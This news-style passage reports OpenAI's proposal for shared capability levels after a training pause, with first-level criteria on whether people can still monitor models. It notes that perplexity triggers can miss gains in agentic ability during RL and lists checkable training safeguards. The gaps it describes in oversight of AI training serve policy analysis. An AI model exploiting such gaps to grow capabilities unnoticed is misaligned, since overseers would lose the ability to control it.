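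By December OpenAI was asking for shared standards too. It argued that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable rules, and that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. Under its proposal, as InfoCom describes it, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each agreed level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

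OpenAI favours defining the levels by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. A developer can measure perplexity throughout pre-training, long before there is a product to evaluate, which is an advantage in a trigger for training rules. But its weaknesses are serious. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and that they don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at acting as an agent during RL, the phase in which OpenAI had to stop training in September, without crossing a perplexity threshold.

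The published values also come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. An examiner inside the company could, and could also check several of the new training safeguards: whether a cluster is offline, how long staff took to respond to an alert, and who approved a run. Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable would require an agreed limit, and OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce one.
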